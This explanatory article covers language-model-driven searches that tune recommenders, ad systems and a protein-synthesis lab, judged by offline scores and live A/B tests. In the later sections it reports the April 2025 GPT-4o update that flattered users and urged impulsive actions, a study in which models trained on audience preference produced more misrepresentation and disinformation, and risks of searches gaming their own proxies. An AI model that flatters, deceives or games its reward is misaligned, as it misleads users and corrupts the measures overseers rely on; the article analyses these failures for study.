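1. Gemini receives the current configuration, the metrics to improve and the experiment journal, a record of earlier changes with their offline and live results. It writes a short edit to the configuration, and a second prompt asks it to find and fix errors.
2. An offline program trains the changed model on logged data, which takes hours, and computes its loss. It sorts the candidates by loss and promotes only those with a statistically significant improvement.
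3. The survivors join a queue for live trials, along with candidates from engineers. The queue normally runs in order of arrival, but engineers can move a candidate forward.
4. An online program checks that the configuration compiles and that the model meets minimum standards. It then waits until a trained version is ready to serve.
5. The online program sends a slice of live traffic to the new model and monitors the metrics.
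6. At the end of the trial, it writes the live results into the journal, and later prompts include them.

Viewers in such a trial may also supply training data. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the ranking method that the search builds on. The team trained each version on a small share of traffic, such as 1%, so that they could compare many models, each trained on data from the viewers it served.

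The system therefore selects among hundreds of architectures mainly by offline loss. The live result is a final test of the candidate, and through the journal it also influences what Gemini proposes next. After the gate succeeded with viewers, the search refined it by changing its mathematical function and adding a step that keeps the numbers on a steady scale.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the journal helps Gemini improve the optimiser, with six runs of 70 ideas for each version of the prompt. Gemini did better with the full history sorted by loss than with no history, only the best few entries, or the full history sorted by date. They judged these runs by offline loss, so the experiment shows that feedback helps but doesn't measure how much the live results add.

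### When the search rewrites its own proxy

Candidates that change only the optimiser or the architecture all predict the same values, so a lower loss means better predictions. A new reward changes those values, so losses under different rewards cannot be compared.

If the reward is minutes watched and every prediction is off by 6 minutes, the mean squared error is 36. In hours, the same predictions are off by 0.1 and the mean squared error is 0.01, although the order of the videos hasn't changed. If the reward were 1 for every video, the model could reach a loss of zero, but its predictions would provide no basis for ranking one video above another.

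A search that chose rewards by loss would therefore favour rewards that are easy to predict. Wang and colleagues give the example of a reward based only on clicks, which has a lower loss than one that also includes satisfaction, because satisfaction is harder to predict.

For reward candidates, Gemini instead queries the viewing logs for signals that correlate with desirable behaviour, such as watching for a long time. It built a reward with three new parts: whether the viewer is actively engaging with the site, how attached the viewer is to the channel, and a measure of the video's quality.

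With this change, the search edits its own proxy, since the reward defines what the ranking model optimizes. As with Eureka, the search therefore needs a separate measure of success that the candidates can't alter. YouTube uses the live metrics for this.

Correlations in the logs are a weaker check than a live trial. People who like a channel watch its videos for longer, but they might have found those videos anyway, so recommending more of them need not increase viewing. A live trial can test whether it does, but only for the candidates that reach that stage. Because the queries tend to pick out signals linked to engagement, a signal that matters to viewers but has little connection with engagement would probably never get a trial.

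### Small gains on two levels

Wang and colleagues report live results for six changes using two metrics, one covering all of YouTube and the other only the part of the site where the model ranks videos. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Change | Whole of YouTube | That part of the site |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser (RMSprop instead of Adagrad) | +0.06%* | +0.12%* |
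| Training 4 times as fast | −0.01% | +0.06% |
| Training a further 2 times as fast | +0.01% | +0.09%* |
| Gate | +0.06%* | +0.14%* |
| Refined gate | −0.02% | +0.12%* |
| New reward | +0.03%* | +0.13%* |

Five of the six changes significantly raised the local metric, but only three raised the site-wide one. The two training changes were meant to save computing time without making recommendations worse, so a result near zero counts as a success for them. Together they made training eight times as fast, which also let the search test more candidates offline.

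For a gain of 0.03% to be statistically significant, its confidence interval must extend less than 0.03 percentage points to either side. If a metric's standard deviation across viewers equals its mean, each group would need about 85 million viewers, although adjusting for each viewer's earlier habits can reduce the number.

The refined gate raised the local metric by 0.12% with no detectable gain for YouTube as a whole, possibly because it drew viewing away from other parts of the site. Wu and colleagues saw a clear case of such a shift in 2024, when they removed a correction for what viewers do if they leave a list of suggestions without clicking. The watch page's contribution rose by 0.2% (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.26), while the metric for the whole site fell by 0.46% (0.43 to 0.49).

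Suppose, for example, that the page has room for one video, and a viewer who ignores it finds something worth 8 points elsewhere on YouTube.

| Video | Chance of a click | Value if clicked | Expected value from the watch page | Expected value from all of YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 + 0.5 × 8 = 9.0 |
| B | 60% | 9 | 5.4 | 5.4 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.6 |

A search scored on the watch page alone would choose B, and YouTube as a whole would do worse.

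Human engineers' earlier work on the same ranking method produced some larger gains. Wu and colleagues launched the first version after it produced a gain of 0.21% (0.04 to 0.38), then launched an improved model of clicking after it added 0.66% (0.60 to 0.72). The metrics may differ, though, and large gains are harder to find in a system that engineers have already improved, so these results don't show that people are better at the task.

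Wang and colleagues compare the six changes with the existing, human-designed model, not with other launches by engineers. The automated search has a clearer advantage in volume. The number of experiments rose from 1–10 a week to roughly 100, and by the team's count, the engineering time per experiment fell from 1–10 hours to zero. That count apparently excludes the time people still spend reviewing results.

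More trials also produce more lucky results. If 40 useless changes went to live viewers each week, on average one would show a significant gain in a given metric by chance. Wang and colleagues do not report the failed trials, so readers can't tell how many trials it took to get the six results. Those results are probably somewhat inflated because they were selected for showing gains.

### Tuning with no offline score

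Every candidate that Gemini proposes for YouTube must pass an offline check before it reaches viewers. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search on Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos, that scores candidates only by users' behaviour in live results. YouTube's engineers had already tuned reward settings, such as the weight of each objective, through live experiments in 2024, but on Discover a language model proposes the settings.

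Skipping the offline stage makes sense here because the logs can show that a signal correlates with longer viewing, but not how much weight it should get when it conflicts with other signals. The drawback is that no offline test stops poor settings before they reach viewers.

The candidates on Discover are settings for combining the predictions of several models. Suppose article X scores 0.3 for likely clicks and 0.2 for quality, and article Y scores 0.2 and 0.4. If clicks have a weight of 1 and quality has a weight of 0.4, X leads 0.38 to 0.36. Raising the weight of quality to 0.6 puts Y ahead, 0.44 to 0.42. The predictions are the same with either weight, so measuring their accuracy can't tell us which weight is better.

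A language model proposes several settings with reasons, and the software uses another prompt to criticise them and remove the weaker ones. It then prepares A/B tests, collects the results and looks for patterns, such as a setting that repeatedly reduces engagement. It adds these patterns to the next prompt and narrows the range of values the model may try. It also keeps a varied set of good candidates, none of which beats another on every metric.

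The best settings for three tasks brought these gains:

| Task | Engagement metric 1 | Engagement metric 2 | Diversity metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which items go on to full ranking | 0.75% | 0.90% | 0.48% |
| Combining scores in the main ranking | 0.62% | 0.19% | 0.06% |
| Making the final list more varied | 0.21% | 0.29% | 3.43% |

The percentages are larger than YouTube's, but the metrics are unnamed and the products differ, so comparing them is weak evidence of which search is better. Wu, Chen and colleagues also used live tests to compare designs of the search itself. Without the criticism step, the gains on the first task fell to 0.29%, 0.26% and 0.06%. They don't report repeating the search with each design, so part of that difference could be luck in which settings each search tried.

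### Guardrails and human review

YouTube's search for model changes applies guardrail metrics at two points. Gemini's prompt includes an instruction to keep an unnamed metric from rising by more than 1%. This can steer Gemini away from obviously bad proposals, but it can't guarantee the limit because Gemini can't know how viewers will respond to a change. During the live trial, the online program compares the metrics with their thresholds and can stop the experiment, but only after some viewers have used the worse version.

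The ranking method also gives an automated search some protection against candidates that raise the main metric just by sacrificing another objective. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that a change to the architecture could accidentally shift the balance between objectives. With fixed weights, one such change moved a secondary objective by 13.15%. When training adjusted the weights automatically, the same change moved it by 1.46%.

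According to Wang and colleagues, engineers need only supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. They can also steer the search with extra instructions. Without them, Gemini tended to propose tiny changes, such as a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11, so the engineers instructed it to divide its proposals between exploration, refinement and new ideas.

Other teams keep people more closely involved. On Google Discover, an engineer must review each A/B test before it starts. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes another industrial recommender whose engineers set the objective and the direction of the search, review the final model and control the live experiment. Offline scores guide the search, and the live experiment is a final test. It showed a 0.23% increase in search volume.

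Reviewing a candidate before its trial can protect viewers from a bad one, while reviewing it afterwards only affects whether the company launches it. But at 100 experiments a week, carefully reviewing every candidate would use up much of the time that automation saves.

### What the live metrics leave out

Wang and colleagues call their goal long-term user satisfaction but do not name the metrics in their results. They mention watch time as one example of a live metric. YouTube's help pages give "long-term viewer satisfaction" as a goal of the recommender without defining it.

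*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) describes "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five in a survey. Few viewers answer these surveys, so YouTube uses a model to predict everyone else's ratings and checks its predictions against some real answers it holds back. If a search used predicted ratings as its score, it could raise the score by exploiting the model's errors as well as by improving the recommendations.

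The choice of metric can determine whether a change is accepted. When YouTube added watch time to its recommender in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change because it thought viewers were getting more value. An automated search that scored candidates on views, or had a strict guardrail on views, would have rejected it.

PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* reports a September 2026 interview with Todd Beaupré, who is responsible for growth and discovery at YouTube. Beaupré said the company measures long-term value by whether people return and feel YouTube was worthwhile, and that no single metric is enough. The interview included no data on how well the metrics capture long-term value.

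Whether viewers keep returning also takes a long time to measure. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed 2 million occasional users of a large recommendation platform and found that only about 2.3% had become frequent users after five months. In a longer analysis, the median time to make that change was 14 weeks. A live trial that lasts days or a few weeks would miss most such changes, so it has to rely on earlier behaviour that predicts them. It would also miss slower shifts in viewers' habits caused by the new recommendations.

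Even a perfect measure of whether viewers return would not show whether they are better off, since some return because they value the videos and others because they find it hard to stop. *Long-Term User Value* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) argues that engagement alone can't establish long-term value. It recommends evidence of what people say they want, and outside surveys that ask whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost self-control. Wang and colleagues report no such survey for the six changes. Their results are good evidence that the search can raise YouTube's chosen metrics, but not that it improves viewers' lives.

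## Advertising, shopping and chat systems selected on user behaviour

YouTube's search puts the results of live tests into later prompts. Companies that sell advertising and goods run similar searches, but several test on live users only once, after the search has picked a winner. *EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search at the e-commerce company Alibaba. *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, and *NOVA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the technology company Tencent. Kuaishou also runs the systems in *A/B Agent* and *AgentX*, where live results guide later proposals. *Self-EvolveRec* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces the users with a simulator.

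| System | What guides the search | Live test | Do live results steer later proposals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRec | Accuracy on recorded data, for up to 50 rounds | 7 days, 20% of users in each group | No |
| RecHarness | Accuracy on recorded data | 7 days, 10% of traffic | No |
| NOVA | Accuracy on recorded data, for up to 10 rounds | 6 days, 5% of traffic | No |
| A/B Agent | Live sales and guardrail metrics | Five tests of 1 or 2 days, each on 10% of traffic | Yes |
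| AgentX | Live results, after a review of each idea | 100 launches in three weeks | Yes |
| Self-EvolveRec | Accuracy on recorded data, plus criticism from simulated users | None | No |

### A live test at the end

EvoRec improves a model that recommends products in advertisements. In each round, a language model proposes a change, drawing on research papers and a record of earlier rounds. EvoRec then trains the changed recommendation model and measures how well it predicts users' next choices. Some changes reduced accuracy, including a new loss function that cut it by 0.82%. The largest single gain, 2.31%, came from training the model to distinguish items users chose from popular items they did not choose.

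The winning model was 4 to 6% more accurate than the production model on four measures computed from recorded data. In the live test, it raised advertising revenue by 1.85% and the click-through rate by 1.02%, and both gains were statistically significant. The model was chosen without data from live users, so the live results do not have the upward bias that comes from reporting the same score used to pick the winner.

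In RecHarness, people choose the goal, the accuracy measure and a list of permitted kinds of change, such as a new loss function or a different architecture. A bandit algorithm, the type of method Ascend used to divide visitors among web pages, picks which kind to try next, and a language model writes the change. For a kind of change with s successes and f failures, the algorithm draws a random number from a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, whose mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The kinds with the highest draws get the next trials. A kind that succeeded in three of four trials has a mean of 0.67, but an untried one would still draw a higher number a third of the time, so the search keeps exploring.

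The selected candidate raised a measure of value to advertisers by 2.08% (confidence interval 1.74 to 2.44), revenue by 0.53% (0.34 to 0.73) and exposure by 0.56% (0.44 to 0.68). If exposure means the number of advertisements shown, revenue per advertisement hardly changed, and the extra revenue came from showing more advertisements. Ling and colleagues report no measure of what viewers thought of this.

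### How often NOVA's changes succeed

NOVA changes the architecture of models that predict conversions, such as purchases after someone sees an advertisement. A language model writes four candidates per round. A reviewing step rejects code that would run but breaks a rule of the prediction model's design, for example by giving that model access to the outcome it should predict. Four other language models rank the remaining candidates, and the top one gets a quick local test and then full training on recorded data.

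Liu and colleagues count a round as a success if it raises AUC by at least 0.10 percentage points. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random case that led to a conversion higher than a random case that did not. NOVA succeeded in 53.3% of rounds when it resized an existing architecture and in 51.7% when it adapted designs from research papers. The table breaks down the results for adapting designs.

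| Outcome of a round | NOVA | Best rival system | Engineers' past work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No candidate followed the design rules | 13.3% | 19.6% | 16.9% |
| The chosen candidate failed the local test | 11.7% | 15.2% | 43.7% |
| The candidate trained but improved too little | 23.3% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Success | 51.7% | 28.3% | 31.0% |

The engineers worked earlier and under different conditions, so the last column is only a rough comparison. All of these rates come from recorded data, and Liu and colleagues report a live test of just one candidate.

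NOVA sorts tasks into four levels by how much they change the model: tuning a single structural setting, resizing a model within limits, adapting a published design, and inventing a new architecture. The experiments covered the middle two. Separately, operational risk helps determine whether NOVA runs by itself or a person must confirm the selected plan and code before testing.

NOVA took six rounds to produce the model that was tested on live users. In the third round, a version passed every check but improved less than expected. Inspection of the code showed that one part of the training compared predictions for one goal with outcomes for another. NOVA corrected this and added a rule against it. The fifth version made worse predictions for all three of the model's goals, so in the sixth round NOVA went back to the fourth version and adjusted one weight. In the live test, the resulting model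 raised the value of goods sold by 1.25%, 1.70% and 2.02% for the three goals. Tencent plans to deploy it fully. The live result did not influence the search that produced the model.

### Live results that steer the search

A/B Agent adjusts how a shopping section of Kuaishou's app ranks products. It starts from a library of past experiments, and language models score its draft strategies before one goes live. On past strategies, the overall score correlated with live results at 0.67. After each live test, A/B Agent compares the strategy with earlier ones and either fine-tunes it or tries another approach. People can stop a strategy that threatens the system, but they do not edit strategies or judge their benefits.

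The comparison uses a single score:

U = Σ wⱼ ρⱼ Δⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −ρₖ Δₖ).

The first sum covers the main metrics and the second covers the guardrail metrics. Δ is the measured change, ρ is a confidence weight between 0 and 1, w is the metric's importance, and λ sets the penalty for harming a guardrail. Kuaishou's weights are not public. In the table, all of them are set to 1, and the value of goods sold is the only main metric.

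| Strategy | Change in goods sold (confidence interval) | Total fall in guardrails | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.12% (−3.38 to 5.62) | 1.67 | −0.54 |
| 2 | +2.57% (0.20 to 4.93) | 1.37 | 1.20 |
| 3 | +2.90% (0.38 to 5.43) | 0.11 | 2.79 |
| 4 | +3.25% (1.41 to 5.10) | 0 | 3.25 |
| 5 | +4.83% (2.38 to 7.27) | 0 | 4.83 |
| Engineers' final version | +2.68% (−0.22 to 5.58) | 0.73 | 1.95 |

The agent took 8 days and the engineers took 14, but the intervals overlap heavily, so the steady improvement is uncertain. The difference between strategy 5 and the engineers' version is 2.15 percentage points. If the intervals are 95% intervals, the standard error of that difference is about 1.9, so it could easily be chance. The guardrail changes are even less certain, since every interval includes zero, and the agent may therefore have reacted partly to noise. The 4.83% probably overstates the gain,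 because it is the highest of five noisy readings and *A/B Agent* reports no separate final test.

Orders rose by only 1.05% under strategy 5, which implies that the average order value rose by almost 4%. Customers may have found better products or just more expensive ones, and the sales figures don't show which.

AgentX works on a larger scale. In three weeks, three copies of it produced 374 ideas for Kuaishou's main feed and its local-services business. Reviewers and automatic checks passed 106 of them, 100 reached live users, and 10 did well enough for full rollout. Nearly two thirds of the rejected ideas failed because the setting they needed was already in use or reserved for another experiment. When a change fails a live test, the software records why, and it consults these records before making new proposals.

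If all 100 launched changes had been useless, chance would have produced two or three significant gains in a given metric, so luck probably accounts for only some of the ten successes. The eight successes in the main feed add up to a 0.56% increase in time spent in the app. Engineers' ideas succeeded about twice as often as AgentX's (5.1% compared with 2.7%), but each copy of AgentX ran eight times as many experiments at once as an engineer.

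### Simulated users

Recorded data are a poor guide to live results. In a separate study with AgentX, 104 new model designs beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's ranking model on public datasets. Kuaishou tested 22 of them on live users, and only 5 brought an improvement. A realistic simulation of users could be a better guide than recorded data, without exposing real users to bad candidates.

Kim and colleagues give a language model a real user's history and a short personality description, such as how varied the person's interests are. The model then critiques a list of recommendations as that user might, for example by noting that the user wanted cheap accessories and got expensive electronics. A summary of many critiques guides the next change to the recommender's code. Candidates are still selected by their accuracy on real people's recorded choices, so favourable critiques from the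 simulated users are not enough for a candidate to be selected.

On a dataset of CD purchases, the recommender put the right item in its top five out of 100 in 48.7% of cases when the search used only accuracy scores. Adding the critiques raised this to 51.0%, and also adding a tool that checks for technical faults raised it to 51.6%. When the search also updated that tool as the recommender changed, the figure was 52.7%.

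The simulator is much less reliable as a substitute for a person. Given 20 candidate items, it identified the one a user really chose 35% of the time for CDs and 22% for electronics. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, and a simple recommendation model scored 29% and 22%. These results are good enough for using simulated users to suggest what to fix, but they only weakly support using them to decide what to launch.

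Kim and colleagues also use two other simulators as a stand-in for A/B tests. Both imitate users who were not part of the search, and the second also uses a different kind of personality description. The average satisfaction rating for a CD recommender rose from 4.6 to 5.0 out of 10 in the first and from 4.6 to 4.9 in the second. These tests guard against improvements that appear only in the simulator used for the search. But all three simulators are language models and may misrepresent people in the same ways, and the study includes no live users to reveal such errors.

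### A favourable test and a bad release

A favourable A/B test is good evidence that the new version improved the chosen metrics for the test's participants while it ran. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after such a test and withdrew it within days. Staff had combined several changes into one candidate and decided whether to release it. This was ordinary model selection rather than evolutionary search, in which a program generates variants and builds on the best.

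OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models with several such signals, which rate answers and make highly rated ones more likely. It believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the problem worse, in its view, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

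Tests on fixed datasets looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because users had responded well.

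The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a weak check on this problem because its metrics included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. A model that has learned to get approval by agreeing with people will also get it from new users. Testing the winning candidate on new users removes the effect of lucky measurements, but it cannot correct a flaw that the training signal and the test share.

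### Models trained to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model on an audience's preferences makes it less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social-media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

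For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the message the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages. This is a single round of selection and training, much simpler than the searches at Kuaishou or Tencent. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items for false or harmful content.

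The table gives the results for text feedback. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of contests against it.

| Task and model | Contests won | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
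| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of the false claims were small but consequential. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

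The paper's summary makes the trade-off look sharper than this because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that came from a different training method. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%. With one pitch per product, that is about 3 more misleading pitches in 1,024, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

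Qwen's social-media disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49, an increase that is probably not due to chance. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, so the effect is not universal. El and Zou measured five kinds of problem, and the rate of problems rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, which makes a general tendency plausible.

It is less clear that false claims won over the audience. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose even though it won hardly any more contests, so some of the rise may be a side effect of further training. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help show how much.

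El and Zou also tested the sales result on people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same share as the simulated audience. Participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, so the test does not show that real sales would rise.

### Would better guardrails and longer tests catch this?

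The GPT-4o update supports the case for better guardrails, because OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and began adding one after the rollback. False sales claims are even easier to check for, because a program can compare each pitch with the product description before any customer sees it. El and Zou made this comparison afterwards.

A guardrail only covers harms that somebody has thought to measure. OpenAI's staff had thought of sycophancy but had not made it a launch test. Detecting rare problems also requires large samples. If 1.27% of pitches are misleading, a sample of 100 will contain no misleading pitches more than a quarter of the time.

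A warning must also be able to stop a launch. OpenAI's expert testers raised a warning, but the company gave more weight to the favourable metrics. The Kuaishou systems allow similar trade-offs. In A/B Agent's formula, a large enough rise in sales makes up for a worse guardrail result. In AgentX, a change that does moderate harm can pass human review if its benefit is large. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. This addresses the weakness more directly than adding another metric would.

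The case for longer tests is weaker. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That suggests a longer test might have helped. But the problem became clear within two days of the full release, and the later account says the A/B tests lacked the right signals. More days of the same ratings might have produced the same favourable result with a narrower confidence interval.

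Longer tests help when users eventually discover the harm and react to it. A customer who expected a silicone watch case may return the product, so a test that runs long enough to count returns could detect the false claim. Someone who reads the wrong death toll may never learn of the mistake. In that case the reader's behaviour would not reveal the error, and finding it would require checking the number against the original article.

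## Protein synthesis optimised by GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

A robotic laboratory can try thousands of candidates without exposing any users to the bad ones, and use the measurements to guide the search. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe such a search, run by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Over six months, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston mixed them and measured the results.

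### Dollars per gram

Cells make a protein by copying DNA into RNA and then following the RNA's instructions. In cell-free protein synthesis, researchers break open bacteria and collect the liquid from inside them, called the lysate, which contains the machinery for both steps. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts and a source of energy. They don't have to grow living cells for each new protein, so the method is useful for testing many designs quickly.

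The best amount of one ingredient often depends on the amounts of the others, so good recipes are hard to find by intuition. Smith and colleagues looked for a cheap way to make superfolder green fluorescent protein, a common benchmark. The protein glows green under blue light, and its brightness indicates how much of it a reaction has made.

The score is

cost per gram = cost of the ingredients per litre / grams of protein per litre.

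The cost per gram is the recipe's cost, taken from a price list, divided by its measured protein yield. Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) set the previous record in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, and had released an early version in August 2025. A litre of their recipe cost $1,676 and yielded 2.4 grams of protein, or $698 per gram.

Lysate and DNA accounted for over 90% of that cost. Cheaper versions of the other ingredients could therefore save little, but a higher yield would spread the cost of the lysate and DNA over more protein. The score includes only the cost of the ingredients, not the cost of plates, labour or the robots' time.

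### One plate from design to result

A plate is a plastic tray with 384 small wells. GPT-5 designs 78 recipes for each plate, and the robots make each recipe in four wells. Another 48 wells hold known amounts of the protein for calibration, and the remaining 24 are for controls.

Each well holds 20 microlitres (µL), less than a drop of water. The standard protocol uses 9 µL for lysate, DNA and a basic buffer, and GPT-5's design fills the other 11. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface* contains an example with 17 ingredients that total exactly 11 µL, including 2.9 µL of a potassium salt solution, 1.2 µL of the sugar ribose and 0.6 µL of water.

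Before the robots make anything, a program called a validation schema checks each plate design's layout, controls and number of replicates, and whether each ingredient is available and its volume allowed. Some designs failed, so GPT-5 generated twice as many as the team needed. The schema works like the first stage of AlphaEvolve's cascade. It checks whether the robots can make a recipe, but not whether the recipe will produce protein.

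Ginkgo's software then converts the design into instructions for the machines. One machine uses sound to move tiny droplets of GPT-5's chosen ingredients into the wells, and others add the DNA and lysate. The plate usually stays at 30 °C for 20 hours. The robots dilute the contents and measure the fluorescence, which software converts into grams of protein per litre using the calibration wells. GPT-5 receives the yields in a data file.

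Test conditions varied between plates. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. Others were incubated for only six hours but were shaken, depending on which machines were free. Some of the variation in scores may therefore come from the laboratory's schedule.

### Batches instead of a population

This search is an iterative batch optimisation. GPT-5 designs a large batch of recipes and the laboratory tests them. GPT-5 then uses the results to design the next batch, so the yields serve as a selection score.

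Evolutionary systems such as FunSearch pick parents from a stored population, but Smith and colleagues describe no such population. GPT-5 uses the results to choose what to build on, so a new recipe doesn't have to be based on any particular old one. It can also learn from failures. In the last round, for example, recipes with no potassium phosphate yielded very little, those with 5 to 10 millimolar (a unit of concentration) did well, and those with more than 25 millimolar yielded almost nothing.

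Large batches suit a laboratory where each reaction takes most of a day but many can run at once. However, the results of one recipe can't inform the design of others in the same batch. The search had only six rounds, whereas AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication program needed 15 successive changes.

### Six rounds and what people changed

Smith and colleagues number the rounds from 0 to 5.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new | Result |
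|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 began without examples or results; staff altered some ingredient stocks | Starting point |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 | Cheaper recipes with similar yields |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients suggested by GPT-5 | Cheaper recipes and higher yields |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA and lysate, web access, a computer, the previous record paper and more detailed data | A large improvement in cost and yield |
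| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported | Cheaper recipes and higher yields |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A new method of grading designs | Similar costs and much higher yields |

The best cost per gram fell in every round. The plate counts for the six rounds add up to 480, the total that Smith and colleagues give. The recipe counts add up to 28,008, but the stated total is 29,527. Some of the per-round figures count only recipes whose results went back to GPT-5, which may explain the difference.

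OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives larger totals of more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues give the same totals, along with almost 150,000 data points, for everything they ran in the six months. They don't explain what was on the roughly 100 additional plates.

In round 0, GPT-5 noted that yields from identical wells varied too much, with a standard deviation of more than 40% of the mean. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions so that the droplet machine could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids from forming. The typical standard deviation fell to 17% of the mean. With four wells per recipe, this cut the standard error of the difference between two similar recipes from about 28% to 12%. Before these changes, a true improvement of 20% would often have gone unnoticed.

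GPT-5 also suggested so many new ingredients that the team asked it to rank them. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale, but staff bought the ingredients that were and added them to its list for round 2 or 3.

The biggest changes came between rounds 2 and 3. Ginkgo switched to a different DNA design and improved how it prepared the lysate. The team also gave GPT-5 web access, data-analysis software and the paper by Olsen and colleagues, whose record it was trying to beat. GPT-5 now received raw fluorescence readings, dispensing errors and actual incubation times as well as yields.

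### How much of the gain came from the search

The best recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record, and its yield was 27% higher. But all the changes before round 3 took effect together, so the results can't show how much each one contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* makes the same point about the new DNA and lysate. Better lysate could raise the yield of an unchanged recipe, and a language model that has read the paper describing the previous record can start from that recipe.

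To separate these effects, the team could have made the best recipe from round 2 with both the old and the new materials, and run round 3 with and without the paper. It could also have made the old record recipe with Ginkgo's lysate. Smith and colleagues instead compared their results with figures that Olsen and colleagues had measured in a different laboratory, so some of the 27% may come from differences between the laboratories.

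At $422 per gram and 3.04 grams per litre, the new recipe costs about $1,283 per litre, 23% less than the old one. The lower cost per litre and the higher yield each account for about half of the reduction in cost per gram.

Most of the saving per litre comes from ingredients that GPT-5 did not control. Ginkgo's standard protocol used 25% lysate instead of the old recipe's 30%, and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of 8.7. Based on the published costs of the other ingredients ($60 per gram of protein before and $26 after), lysate and DNA account for roughly $330 of the $393 saved per litre. With these two changes alone, the old recipe would cost about $560 per gram if its yield stayed the same. But using less lysate could well lower the yield, so GPT-5's choices may have been essential to making the cheaper protocol work.

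There is also good evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful chemistry. Making RNA requires building blocks called nucleotides. The ready-to-use forms are expensive, and Olsen and colleagues had saved money by starting from simpler ones, called nucleoside monophosphates. GPT-5 suggested these before it had seen their paper, along with ribose and potassium phosphate, which were also important in the record recipe. It did not prioritise nicotinamide, which is in the record recipe and all six of the best recipes, so it may have taken that idea from the paper.

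Round 4 is probably the clearest evidence that the search itself helped. Costs fell and yields rose in that round, although Smith and colleagues report no major change in tools or materials. The comparison was still not controlled, because Ginkgo prepared several batches of lysate during the study.

Michael Jewett, who led the team behind the previous record, told *Nature* that the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his own and that it was hard to know how much his team's paper had helped. Buntz (2026) quotes these remarks in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* and also interviewed Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty, who said that people chose the problem, the goal and the limits of the experiments, and GPT-5 worked out the details of the designs.

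### Small wells and tubes

The search took place in small wells, but the $422 figure comes from 2-millilitre tubes that people prepared by hand. After round 3, the team picked a varied set of low-cost recipes and retested them in tubes and in plates with 96 larger wells. GPT-5 received the results from the larger wells, but Smith and colleagues don't mention giving it the tube results, which seem to have served only as a final test.

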